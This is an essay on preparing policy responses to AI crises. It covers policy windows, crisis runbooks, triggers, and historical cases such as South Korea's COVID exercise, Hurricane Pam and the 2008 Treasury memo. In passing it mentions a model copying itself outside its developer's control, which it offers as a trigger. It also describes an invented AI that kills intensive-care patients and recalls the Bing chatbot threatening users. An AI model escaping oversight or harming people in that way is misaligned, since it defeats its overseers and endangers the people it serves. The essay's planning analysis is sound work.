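This evidence is strong on AI's abilities but weaker on emergencies. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would not require an emergency government response. Underestimating AI's hacking skill is more worrying, because a sudden improvement can lead to a cyberattack within weeks.

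### Kingdon's policy windows

The idea of a policy window comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who published his study of the US federal government in 1984. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis*, he thought that noticing a problem, developing options and choosing one happen separately, in three "streams", rather than one after another.

The problem stream is what officials are paying attention to, which can change overnight. The policy stream is the supply of proposed solutions, which researchers, officials and campaigners circulate and revise, often for years, until they look workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists and the public. The politics stream is whether the people in power have a motive and an opportunity to act, which depends on elections, interest groups and the national mood. Large changes become possible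 when all three come together, but most of these windows close before anybody uses them.

Attention shifts much faster than people can develop solutions, so the solutions usually have to be ready beforehand. Kingdon wrote that "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". He called the most effective of them policy entrepreneurs, people with the knowledge, connections and persistence to attach a favourite proposal to whatever problem comes up. A ready proposal can also keep a window open, since officials are more likely to stay interested in a problem they think they can solve.

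A shock alone does not open a policy window. Kingdon thought that even major events may fail to hold attention unless they confirm a worry people already have. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews later research, including Thomas Birkland's finding that a shock's effect depends on whether the public was already interested, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to act. The causes and harms of AI incidents may be unclear, because it can take weeks to establish what a system did and why.

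Signé also describes a study of how public attention to AI affects the US Congress. When people on social media discussed AI's economic effects, politicians followed, but discussion of its ethics had no such influence. Someone preparing for a window might therefore want to prepare the economic case too. Even with public attention, a proposal that reaches the agenda can still fail in the bargaining that follows.

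Kingdon's theory is popular partly because it is flexible. Researchers applied it in 311 studies between 2000 and 2014, but Cairney and Zahariadis warn that its main terms are hard to measure. An open policy window is easy to identify after a law has passed but much harder to identify in advance. The theory is a good reason to have proposals ready, but nobody can use it to estimate how likely they are to succeed.

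Some American crisis laws have drawn on existing drafts, and the blogger gabsherm gives three examples in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*. The 2008 bank rescue grew out of a three-page Treasury proposal written months earlier. Within weeks of the September 11, 2001 attacks, surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act. After the SolarWinds hack of 2020, Congress wrote a law on reporting cyber incidents that relied heavily on recommendations a commission had published nine months before the hack became public.

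These cases were chosen because they fit the theory, and nobody has counted the drafts that were never used. In all three, the proposals also came through people inside government, as gabsherm points out, so an outside campaign group with an excellent draft may still have nobody in government to give it to.

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to international agreements. They think the rivalry between the US and China makes binding rules on advanced AI close to impossible for now. A crisis could change this by forcing faster decisions and making them harder to block. They expect crises to produce rules of some kind, but not reliably good ones, and the rules may be badly designed if governments have prepared nothing.

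The research institute Chatham House recommends drafting agreements before anyone is willing to sign them. Its example is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. American officials had drafted the amendment years before it became politically possible. Tabletop exercises suggest that negotiating from scratch would not work. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which international negotiations were too slow for the invented crisis, and governments knew only what the AI developer chose to tell them.

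### The "February 2020" checklist

In early 2026, someone who works on AI policy wrote a memo telling colleagues to prepare for a "February 2020" moment, when AI would suddenly become the most important issue in the world, as COVID-19 did in early 2020. The author posted it on LessWrong later in 2026, after hearing that it had helped some people respond to the Hugging Face attack. The author thinks a crisis may finally let good policies through, as many people in the field assume, but that nobody will have time during the crisis to work out what those policies are.

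The memo gives three examples of people using what they already had. After September 11, the US government turned old reports on intelligence and law enforcement into new laws. It also picked Iraq as an enemy because of history, which the author considers a bad result of the same habit. In 2008, Ben Bernanke, the head of the Federal Reserve, had studied the Great Depression for years, and he worked with Henry Paulson and Timothy Geithner, who knew the markets and the people in them. In 2020, Anthony Fauci drew on 30 years of experience with epidemics and the relationships he had built over that time.

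These examples support the claim that people in a crisis fall back on what they know, but they are weaker support for written plans. Bernanke's knowledge took decades to acquire, and no checklist could have replaced it. Iraq also shows that a terrible idea can be ready when a crisis comes, so people who plan for a crisis should also consider which bad proposals will be ready.

The author asked people in the San Francisco Bay Area who expected drastic change within two or three years what they would do when it came. They had no specific answer. Typically, they planned to fly to Washington and talk to everyone they knew there. The author admitted that he or she had not finished a plan either.

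The memo recommends that every AI organisation have a runbook for each of the one to three crises it considers most likely to make AI the top issue in American life, and update it twice a year. A runbook is a written list of who does what, and in what order, when a crisis begins. The tasks should be specific enough for staff to start immediately. The author expects most guesses about the crisis to be wrong, but thinks an imperfect plan is better than none.

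Writing the runbook also helps planners find out what is missing now. They imagine the crisis, go through the tasks and ask what they would wish they had already done. If the first task is to brief a Senate committee and nobody in the organisation knows the committee's staff, someone should start meeting them this month. If the second is to circulate a draft law and none exists, someone should write it.

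One of the memo's readers suggested practising for a crisis in which, within 3 to 12 months, someone releases a freely downloadable model that can find and exploit security holes without human help. Thousands of new hackers attack anything undefended, and the damage is bad enough to cause a recession. Someone who replied expected politicians to ban open models. A ban would treat the event as a security problem and leave out the danger of AI systems that pursue their own goals. An organisation that worries about that danger would need to have a view on open models and an explanation of how the event relates to the danger ready in advance.

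A runbook's value depends on how much it helps in a crisis the planner didn't predict. Suppose it takes 2 units of effort a year, and each year there is a 10% chance of a crisis in which it could help. A runbook for the right crisis does 50 units of good, and the planner has a 30% chance of guessing right. The expected benefit is 10% × 30% × 50, or 1.5 units, which is less than the effort. But if the contacts and drafts in it would do 10 units of good in a different crisis, they add 10% × 70% × 10, or 0.7 units. The total is then 2.2 units, so the runbook is worth writing. Planners should therefore start with the parts that would help in several crises. Even this kind of planning needs a rough forecast, because if the chance of a crisis were 5%, the expected benefit would be only 1.1 units and the runbook would not be worth the effort.

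An organisation can also put its plan into action too early. If it announces an emergency that turns out to be nothing, it makes other people's warnings less believable, as false tornado alarms do. The author accepts this risk but expects the opposite mistake to be more common, because people will be embarrassed to act first and will open the runbook too late, like the people who sat in the smoky room because nobody else got up.

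Another reader doubted that events always move so fast. The New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programme of economic reform, began about three and a half years after the 1929 stock market crash, and the law that followed the SolarWinds hack did not pass until 2022. Some events do leave time to think, but nobody knows at the start which ones will, and a group with a draft loses little if it gets another year to improve it.

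### Deciding before the pressure starts

Planning early also helps because people's judgment gets worse under pressure. A LessWrong post on preparing for warning shots compares advance commitments to choosing rules behind a veil of ignorance, before people know how the rules will affect them. An AI company that decides today which kinds of incident would make it suspend a model does not yet know whether that model will be an experiment or its main source of income. If it waits to decide until an incident involves its main source of income, it will have a reason to judge the incident less serious.

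A comment on a related post gives two reasons why planning ahead could matter so much for AI. First, if businesses and governments already depend on the system that went wrong, switching it off will be expensive, and they will prefer a patch that removes the immediate problem. Second, the companies best placed to discover an alarming incident would also lose the most if it became public.

A promise to respond to "strong evidence" leaves open what evidence would be strong enough. Amodei has said he would support much stronger regulation if there were better evidence of imminent, concrete danger, and if that danger were specific enough to write rules for. This is a reasonable position, but somebody still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, probably in the middle of an argument about money. People can instead check for a trigger, which is an observable event that sets a prepared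 action in motion, such as a model copying itself to a computer outside the company's control.

Triggers may also help when change is too gradual to shock anyone. In experiments, Rachit Dubey found that people keep adjusting their idea of what is normal. They saw climate change as more urgent when he showed them whether a lake had frozen each winter than when he showed them a temperature curve. Weekly releases of slightly better AI models are like the curve. If people listed events in 2026, they could see in 2028 that several had happened, even if none had felt like a turning point.

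People can ignore a written trigger, and a company can rewrite its own policy just before it becomes inconvenient. The commitment is stronger if it is public and outsiders can check it. The list of triggers may also miss the real emergency, so a plan needs a person with the authority to act without a trigger.

### Why a warning shot can fail

A warning shot is useful only if people understand what it means. Elmore illustrates this with an invented disaster in which an AI system controlling the machines in intensive care units concludes that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients were dead, and kills several thousand of them. At first, one hospital would blame a power cut, another would blame a faulty update, and a family might suspect murder. Early news reports would not mention misaligned AI. By the time investigators found the cause, many people would have stopped following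 the story, and some would be debating whether the patients should have been kept alive.

ChatGPT was an effective warning shot for Elmore, while millions of other people saw the same program and started using it to write emails. She knew enough about linguistics to have firm ideas about what a computer would need to hold a conversation. When ChatGPT did it without any of those things, she concluded that AI more capable than people would arrive in her lifetime. She left her job in another field and was running PauseAI US within months.

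The writer Gwern Branwen thinks "warning shot" is a conclusion people draw from an event. If nothing terrible happened, one person will call it a narrow escape and another will say it proves the danger was exaggerated. In early 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some users, and many people found it funny because it had no way to carry out the threats.

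In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add that a warning may lead people to focus on the wrong problem. They think a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that humans could survive and learn from, so any survivable disaster will probably involve a weaker system. If a terrorist used such a system to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that the world needed more capable AI for defence.

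Yudkowsky and Soares cite COVID-19 as a warning that did little good. Some experts had long worried about laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, and a pandemic that might have started in a laboratory looked like the ideal moment to restrict it. Five years later, that research was continuing largely as before, and the subject had become more political. But they also see the invasion of Iraq after the September 11 attacks as evidence that a shock can lead to drastic action against something barely related to it, if people in government already want that action. By the same logic, a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if some officials were already convinced that one was needed.

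Elmore and the memo's author disagree about how specific the preparation should be, though they could both be right because they have different audiences in mind. Elmore prefers to teach the public about AI risk in general, because people tend to mistake a detailed scenario for a prediction and may then fail to recognise a different disaster. The public reaction to *AI 2027* gives her view some support. The memo's author wants detailed scenarios for the staff of organisations, because they need to know whom to call.

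### Hoping for a disaster

People on Elmore's side have often told her that they "just have to hope for warning shots". She finds this callous, since the disasters they are hoping for would kill people, and she thinks waiting for them lets people avoid the dull work of persuading others now. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject waiting, because a clear warning may never come and there are already enough warnings.

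This objection is right about waiting for an event, but planning for one does not require waiting for it. A LessWrong guide to warning shots, published after Elmore's post, says the best strategies would work without one and calls relying on them too heavily a common mistake. Campaigners would do most of the preparation anyway, such as getting to know officials, drafting laws and explaining the problem. One of Elmore's readers suggested hoping for "windows of opportunity" instead. An election or an impressive new product can open such a window without hurting anybody.

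Planning for a crisis and pushing for policies now still compete somewhat. When the February 2020 memo appeared, a reader asked whether it was already time to push for policies, and another answered that people should do both. That is easier for a large organisation than for one with three employees, who cannot rehearse a crisis and visit Congress at the same time. A small group should probably begin with the tasks that are useful either way.

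People who have prepared for a warning shot may also mistake ordinary software faults for one. One LessWrong commenter thought the AI safety community could make only so many alarming claims before people stopped listening. Specific triggers make false alarms less likely, because people can check whether a minor fault meets the description.

### What foresight did for OpenAI

Brundage's experience at OpenAI is a harder problem for planners. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were highly confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images, partly because they knew what OpenAI and others were working on. They were right, but he wrote that this "didn't help us prepare *that* much". People still had to examine each system once it existed, and nobody could have guessed some of its risks earlier. They also had to coordinate with other organisations and explain the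 advances to people who had ignored the forecasts. Brundage concluded that having an impact often requires being there when things happen.

The technology scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in regulating new technology. Early on, people know too little about a technology to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, it is much harder to change. He recommended taking reversible steps and continuing to adjust them. A draft law or a list of contacts fits this approach well because it commits nobody to anything until it is needed.

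A runbook sets out how people will respond to an AI event, which is different from foreseeing what AI will be able to do, as Brundage's team did. Some of the work he describes, such as coordinating with other organisations, goes faster if they have agreed on contacts and procedures beforehand. People can also arrange to be there when it happens by getting the right staff into the right jobs in advance. But he gives planners a good reason not to spend months on the details of an imagined system, because his team could not predict the details even when they had the general direction right.

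### Normal technology and general resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that imagining very advanced AI is useful. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. New methods can appear suddenly, but businesses need time to turn them into products, and people need time to change how they work. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity because they had to be redesigned around it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people remaining in control.

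They describe that world in some detail and see no need to look beyond it. They argue that it made sense at the start of the Industrial Revolution to think about an industrial society, but that trying to predict computers would have been futile. If their world arrives, people living in it will be better placed to prepare for the next one.

The record of surprises might not change their minds, because most of the surprises were test results. They note that GPT-4's high score on the American bar exam was weak evidence that it could do a lawyer's job. The point is fair for mathematics problems and ARC-AGI-3, but weaker for hacking, because a model can do damage without a business first reorganising to use it.

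Narayanan and Kapoor recommend building resilience rather than planning for particular catastrophes. Resilience is the capacity to absorb and recover from shocks, including ones nobody foresaw. Some of their measures protect society in general, such as supporting a free press. Others give governments more technical expertise or provide early warning of trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor call these "no regret" policies because they would help whatever happens to AI. They also favour making powerful AI widely available, though they admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They say policymakers should do this cautiously and be ready to change course.

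*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, replies that this way of treating uncertainty has failed before. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" saw that cases were multiplying and expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" thought that very bad outcomes are rare and that the growthers were assuming too much. The growthers were right, and the AI Futures Project thinks governments should have acted on the most plausible account of the virus without waiting for proof.

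The paper anticipates the complaint that it chose a scare that came true and left out those that didn't, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. It responds that it is only arguing for weighing risks with the best tools available and not treating deep uncertainty as safety. That is a good reply, but it does not show how much to spend on any particular risk, and one pandemic cannot settle whether growthers are usually right.

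The AI Futures Project also argues that preparation would be worthwhile even if Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the pace. Many people now wish that earlier generations had built more nuclear power stations and houses, borrowed less, and been more careful with antibiotics. Each of these problems grew slowly and became expensive to fix, so the examples are good evidence for starting early on a problem that is decades away. They are less relevant to planning for surprise, because none of these problems appeared suddenly.

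The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies", and both camps want AI companies to be more open, whistleblowers to have legal protection, developers to report incidents, and countries to cooperate. Someone with a runbook also needs incident reports and early warnings to know when to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to be ready to change course is a kind of planning for surprise, although they do not say what would make them change course.

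They disagree most about who should have access to powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think that limiting it to a few companies creates single points of failure and leaves everyone else less able to defend themselves. The AI Futures Project replies that a government responding to an attack could work faster with a few large companies than with thousands of small ones, just as it can enforce sanctions more easily through banks than through cryptocurrencies. In the hacking crisis that the memo's reader imagined, officials would have to take a side within days. Both camps could support drafting laws on incident reporting and whistleblowers now, but a plan for open models would first have to address this disagreement.

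## Have past crises gone better when people had planned for them?

A runbook is worth writing only if people in a crisis do better with a plan than without one. The most careful test took place in a simulated operating room. *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (Arriaga et al., 2013) tested 17 operating-room teams from three American hospitals in 106 emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team handled half of its emergencies with checklists and the other half from memory. The teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with the checklists and 23% without them.

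Every team did better with the checklists. Each team worked both with and without them, so the gap can't come from better teams being keener on checklists. The gap also remained after adjustments for learning and tiredness. The main weakness is that nobody's life was at stake. Hoffman, in *Crisis Checklists Improve Management of Rarely Occurring Events*, adds that few surgeons volunteered, so stand-ins played the surgeons. A real surgeon might have been less willing to have somebody read instructions aloud.

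Other simulations have mostly agreed. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites one on a surgical ward, where a written aid cut the share of missed steps from 33% to 10%, and explains that stress makes it harder for people to recall what they know. But a trial in primary care, *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, found almost no benefit. Many of the problems were with the equipment. Teams struggled to connect the oxygen tubing or find the glucose, and they misused the adrenaline injector in 76% of attempts. A card telling people to give adrenaline doesn't help if they have never practised with the injector.

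A cardiac arrest is also an easy emergency to plan for. Doctors have treated many of them, so whoever writes the card knows which steps belong on it. The team can see what is happening within moments, has the drugs in the room, and doesn't need permission from a legislature. In a new kind of crisis, people may spend the first week arguing about what has happened. The surgical trial is therefore good evidence for writing down the routine parts of a response, such as whom to call and what to switch off first. We have to rely on history, which is much messier, to find out whether planning helps with events nobody has seen before.

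### South Korea rehearses an unknown disease

On 17 December 2019, two dozen South Korean disease specialists practised responding to a fictional outbreak. In the scenario, a family returned from China with pneumonia of unknown cause and infected colleagues and medical staff. Two weeks later, China announced a real outbreak of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. Lee Sang-won, who helped lead the exercise, called the match "blind luck", according to RNZ's *South Korean emergency exercise led to faster Covid-19 response* (2020).

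The timing was lucky, but the subject was chosen for a reason, as The Japan Times (2022) pointed out. In 2015 South Korea had an outbreak of MERS, a dangerous disease caused by a coronavirus, and the public blamed the health authorities for handling it badly. The country then overhauled its response to epidemics.

*Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency*, by Kim, Kang and colleagues, reports that in 2018 the agency set up a laboratory task force for outbreaks of unknown diseases. It sorted such diseases into five groups by their symptoms and wrote a testing procedure for each. For a respiratory disease, laboratories would check a patient's sample against 31 known viruses, bacteria and fungi. The December exercise showed that this procedure also needed a test that would react to any coronavirus, including one not yet identified.

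It was using that test within three weeks. On 3 January 2020 the task force decided to apply the respiratory procedure to suspected cases from Wuhan and added the general coronavirus test. The first suspected patient, on 7 January, tested negative. On 19 January a sample from a traveller at Incheon airport tested positive, and its genetic sequence matched the one China had released a week earlier. By 24 January all 18 regional public laboratories were running the general test. By 9 March, 118 institutions could together run about 20,000 tests a day. By the end of that month South Korea had recorded 158 deaths and had brought new infections down to around 100 a day without closing most of the country.

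The exercise probably saved less time than the story suggests. The World Health Organization shared a method for detecting the new virus on 13 January, and South Korea's regional laboratories were all able to use a version of it by the end of the month. The general test had given them about a week's start. A week can matter a great deal, because if infections double every four days, a country that acts eight days sooner faces a quarter as many cases. But the later expansion of testing also depended on commercial test kits, fast approval by regulators and private hospitals. The agency is also describing its own success. The exercise was a useful last step in four years of reform, and a country that ran the same exercise without the reforms would have had little to improve.

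### The Treasury's "break the glass" memo

The US Treasury's plan for a banking collapse was much shorter. In early 2008 Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked his staff to work out what the government could do if the financial system failed. Two of them, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, wrote a memo that became known as "Break the Glass", after fire alarms kept behind glass. They took it to Ben Bernanke at the Federal Reserve that April, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*.

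The memo assumed that banks would lose so much on mortgages that they would run short of capital, the funds that absorb a bank's losses. According to Swagel (2009), the memo went through more than a dozen versions and proposed a fund of $500 billion. The government could use the money to buy the bad assets, insure them, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages.

All of this needed a new law, and Swagel could not imagine Congress passing one while the economy was still growing. Even asking was dangerous, because a refusal might set off the panic the Treasury was trying to prevent. So the memo went unused until the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September. Five days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion. (The blogger gabsherm says the three pages had been written months earlier, but seems to be confusing them with the memo.) The House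 of Representatives rejected a longer bill on 29 September, and share prices fell by almost 9% that day. *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions* (Calomiris and Khan, 2015) notes that the fall weakened some of the resistance. Congress passed an amended bill on 3 October.

Paulson had always preferred to buy the bad assets, because he disliked the idea of the government owning banks. *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (Jester, Nason and Norton, 2018), an insider's account, explains why the Treasury dropped that plan. The assets included more than 20,000 different mortgage securities, and the Treasury would have needed until December to hold even small test auctions. A dollar invested in a bank's capital could also support $8 to $12 of lending, whereas a dollar spent on assets bought only a dollar of assets. On 13 October, ten days after Congress passed the law, the Treasury presented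 banks with a scheme to buy stakes in them instead.

Earlier preparation made the switch easier in two ways. Buying stakes had been on the list since the spring, so officials had already thought about it. Jester and colleagues had also doubted Paulson's preferred option and wanted the law to give the Treasury broad powers. The final law let the Treasury buy almost any financial instrument if that was necessary for stability.

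Jester and colleagues, who helped to design the programme, think the investments largely worked, and point out that taxpayers made a profit. The programme was unpopular at the time and is still controversial. The country had a severe recession anyway. Swagel suspects that the rescue itself contributed, because Paulson and Bernanke could win votes only by announcing that the economy was close to collapse, and people who heard this stopped spending. The memo also did not anticipate how Lehman's failure would spread, through a run on money market funds that savers had considered as safe as cash.

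The memo was probably useful even though the forecast was incomplete and the preferred remedy was impractical. We can't tell how useful, because governments had bought stakes in failing banks before, and Treasury officials might have reached the same answer in October without it.

### Hurricane Pam

New Orleans had a far better forecast but benefited much less from it. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on Hurricane Katrina, describes a July 2004 exercise that brought together more than 300 people from federal, state and local bodies. In the exercise's scenario, a hurricane flooded the city, killed 67,000 people and left at least 200,000 more in need of evacuation. Hospital generators failed and rescuers were unable to work. Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. It killed far fewer people than the scenario had projected, but many of the problems were ones the planners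 had listed.

Louisiana first asked the federal emergency agency, FEMA, to pay for this work in 2000. When money arrived in 2004, FEMA found the proposal too expensive. Officials dropped several subjects, including evacuation before the storm, which they told the Senate other plans already covered. But according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006), Senator Susan Collins said the states had wanted to simulate an evacuation from a storm that broke through the levees, and had to settle for a milder storm and no evacuation. FEMA then postponed a follow-up meeting because it could not find $15,000 for travel, about 1% of the more than $1.5 million it eventually committed to the project.

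At a transport meeting in late July 2005, planners judged that they were less than 10% of the way through planning how to move people. They wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in position 50 hours before a hurricane arrived, although one FEMA official thought the job would take 5,000 buses a day. The city's emergency chief told them that the city had reserved buses but lacked drivers. No level of government followed this up. FEMA received a draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina hit.

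Even so, the unfinished plans helped. Rescue crews carried thousands of people to high ground, as the planners had proposed, and some went on to medical centres that the workshops had designed. Others waited on dry ground for days without food or water because the transport meant to collect them never came. The Senate committee concluded that the exercise had improved the response, and that finishing it earlier would have helped much more. The planners already knew that about 100,000 residents had no transport, but nobody had hired drivers, so better forecasting would have added almost nothing.

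### Britain's plan for influenza

In 2019, experts at home and abroad considered Britain one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic. It had a national strategy from 2011 and had been running exercises since 2003. In *Module 1*, the first report of the public inquiry into COVID-19, Hallett (2024) concludes that the country was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency.

Hallett's best-known criticism is that officials had prepared for the "wrong pandemic". The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* reports that the plans dealt with influenza and neglected other diseases, including coronaviruses. The government still used its influenza plan to shape the early response, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, and later abandoned the strategy. Ministers had to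 improvise the most drastic measure of the pandemic, the 23 March 2020 order for most people to stay at home, which Hallett calls a previously unimaginable decision.

Hallett thinks better preparation might have reduced deaths and economic damage. But some of the weaknesses identified in the report had little to do with pandemic planning. Heart disease, diabetes and obesity were common, and the health service ran close to full capacity in normal times, so even a perfect coronavirus plan would have run into the same shortage of beds.

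Britain and South Korea had each prepared for a disease they had recently faced. Britain wrote its strategy two years after the swine flu pandemic of 2009, and South Korea wrote its procedures after MERS. The British plan worked best if the planners had guessed the next disease correctly, and if it had been influenza, other countries might now be learning from Britain. The South Korean procedure could have helped with a new influenza as well, because its first step was to find out which disease a patient had.

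### Did better-prepared countries do better?

Four cases are too few to support firm conclusions, and COVID-19 seemed to offer a larger test. In October 2019, researchers published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The United States came first and Britain second. Within months, other researchers were comparing the scores with how the countries had fared in the pandemic.

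The first studies found that higher scores did not predict better outcomes in the pandemic. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, tested the index and a second set of scores, from assessments by visiting experts, and found that neither was correlated with how quickly countries detected the virus or how many people died. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* reached a similar conclusion about OECD countries, which are mostly rich. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* cites several papers in which countries with higher scores had more deaths.

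Nobody seriously believes that laboratories and emergency plans kill people, so something was probably wrong with the comparison. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, repeated it at different dates for the larger countries of the European Union and Britain:

| Deaths counted up to | Correlation between score and COVID-19 deaths per person |
|---|---|
| Early in the pandemic | +0.52 |
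| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |

A positive number means that countries with better scores had more deaths, and a negative number means that they had fewer. Better scores therefore went with more deaths in the spring of 2020, but with fewer 15 months later. The virus reached some countries months before others, so early death counts partly reflected where it had arrived first. Countries that tested more people also recorded more of their deaths from the virus. Many researchers now prefer excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the usual level, because it doesn't depend on testing.

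The later figure is fairer than the early one, but it doesn't prove that preparation worked. A correlation of −0.55 means that the scores account for about 30% of the variation between countries, and wealth, age and trust in government could explain much of that. The edition of the index also matters. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* compares deaths from 2020 to 2024 with the 2021 edition and treats the scores as a measure of what countries could already do, but by 2021 a country could have improved its score in response to the pandemic.

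An index of this kind also measures what a country has, such as laboratories, laws and plans, but can't easily measure whether a minister will use them. New Orleans would have scored well before Hurricane Katrina in 2005 because it had already studied a similar hurricane.

### Why success stories mislead

People remember South Korea's exercise because its scenario came true. Health agencies rehearse many outbreaks that never happen, and newspapers don't write about those rehearsals. An exercise that prepared officials for the wrong disease and made them overconfident would be just as easy to miss, unless a disaster followed and somebody held an inquiry. The famous cases are therefore extreme successes and failures, and we can learn little from them about what an ordinary plan achieves.

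A second problem is that organisations with plans tend to be better run in other ways. Suppose that 100 agencies each face a crisis, and half of them have a plan. Well-run agencies succeed 80% of the time and badly run ones 30% of the time, whether or not they have a plan. If 40 of the 50 agencies with plans are well run, 32 of those will succeed, along with three of the other ten, for a success rate of 70%. If only ten of the 50 agencies without plans are well run, that group's success rate will be 40%. A researcher who compared the two groups would find that the agencies with plans succeeded far more often, even though the plans had no effect.

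In South Korea, the bad experience that led to the exercise also led to better laboratories and a more worried public, so it is hard to tell how much the exercise itself helped. The Treasury example has the same problem, because its secretary had run an investment bank and expected trouble. The surgical trial is the only evidence here that avoids this problem, but it covers only emergencies that doctors already understand. The evidence is therefore strong that planning helps in well-understood emergencies, and weak that it helps in crises generally. Someone could still reasonably bet on the broader claim, because in three of the four histories people used something specific they had prepared: a laboratory procedure, a list of options and a set of medical centres.

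### When shocks led to treaties

Many people who want international rules on AI expect a disaster to bring governments together. Past disasters have had very uneven results:

| Shock | International result |
|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | No treaty; voluntary safety reviews |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | The binding Montreal Protocol, in 1987 |
| Chernobyl nuclear disaster, 1986 | Two binding conventions within five months |
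| SARS epidemic, 2003 | Stronger international health regulations, in 2005 |
| Fukushima nuclear disaster, 2011 | A non-binding action plan |
| Ebola epidemic, 2014 | Calls for coordination, but no new binding agreement |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | A binding pandemic agreement in 2025, without the United States |

The size of a disaster is a poor guide to how well governments respond. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people, yet governments spent over three years negotiating a treaty that has no means of enforcement and postpones the difficult question of how to share samples of new diseases. The ozone hole had caused no visible deaths, but within two years of its discovery governments had agreed to one of the most successful environmental treaties ever signed.

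Much of the work on the ozone treaty came before the shock. Scientists had warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer, and the UN's environment programme had spent years building a forum for negotiations. The chemical company DuPont had fought regulation for a decade, but it now had substitutes to sell and stood to gain from a ban. Diplomats had a problem, a remedy and the support of a powerful industry at the same time, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict.

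The nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima make a good comparison because the International Atomic Energy Agency existed during all three. The harm and regulatory failures at Three Mile Island were American, and other governments were content to study the lessons. Chernobyl's fallout drifted across Europe, and Swedish workers detected it before the Soviet Union had admitted anything. This revealed an obvious gap, since no treaty required a country to warn its neighbours. The Soviet Union was already a member of the agency, which had nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty. The gap no longer existed by the time of Fukushima, which may partly explain why governments settled for less than they had after Chernobyl.

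The Three Mile Island accident prompted American nuclear companies to set up a body that inspected their plants and compared their safety records. After Chernobyl, the industry copied this model worldwide. Even if a crisis doesn't lead to a treaty, it may lead people to build an institution that they can use after the next crisis.

It also helps if everyone agrees on the cause. Investigators could trace the fallout to one reactor, while governments still dispute whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory. The cause of an AI disaster could easily be disputed too. But these are only seven cases, all of them famous, and several theories could fit them. They give good reason to build institutions before a disaster, but they are a poor basis for predicting what any particular disaster will lead to.

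### Why governments prepare too little

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, a 2009 paper by the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, offers a possible explanation for why FEMA couldn't find $15,000 for preparation. Healy and Malhotra compared US election results with federal disaster spending and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparedness before one. They also estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

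A president who follows these incentives will spend on relief after a flood rather than on preventing the damage. Voters can see a cheque or a delivery of food, but they can't easily tell when prevention kept a house dry. The $15 figure is an average for American natural disasters and shouldn't be applied to AI, where the damage is much harder to estimate. The voters' behaviour is more likely to carry over to AI, because a prevented accident would be at least as hard to see as a prevented flood.

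Hallett describes the same temptation among British politicians, who have to choose between urgent problems that voters are complaining about and an event that may never happen. Governments may also neglect planning when they share a risk, because each can wait for another to pay. The Senate committee noted that Louisiana could have paid the $15,000 itself, but it didn't, although no state had more to lose.

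Public demand for preparation is strongest just after a disaster, which affects what governments prepare for. Three years after the September 11 attacks, only two of more than 200 American homeland security exercises dealt with hurricanes, according to PBS (2006). In South Korea, by contrast, the health agency's recent disaster happened to resemble its next one. Lee said the agency's motto was "never again", which is an effective way to raise money to prepare for a repeat of the last crisis.

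AI planners cannot count on that kind of demand before a serious accident. After one, funding is likely to go toward preventing a repeat, so someone who wants to prepare for a different danger will probably have to propose work that addresses both dangers.

### Plans that people used

The plans that people used had an owner who could act on them. South Korea's task force controlled the laboratories that ran its tests, and could start on 3 January without asking anyone for money or a new law. In New Orleans, the plan called for "Local/State/Federal" buses, so each government could assume the others were providing them. The Treasury knew what it wanted to do but could do none of it until Congress voted, so the most useful thing its staff could prepare was the wording of the powers they would need.

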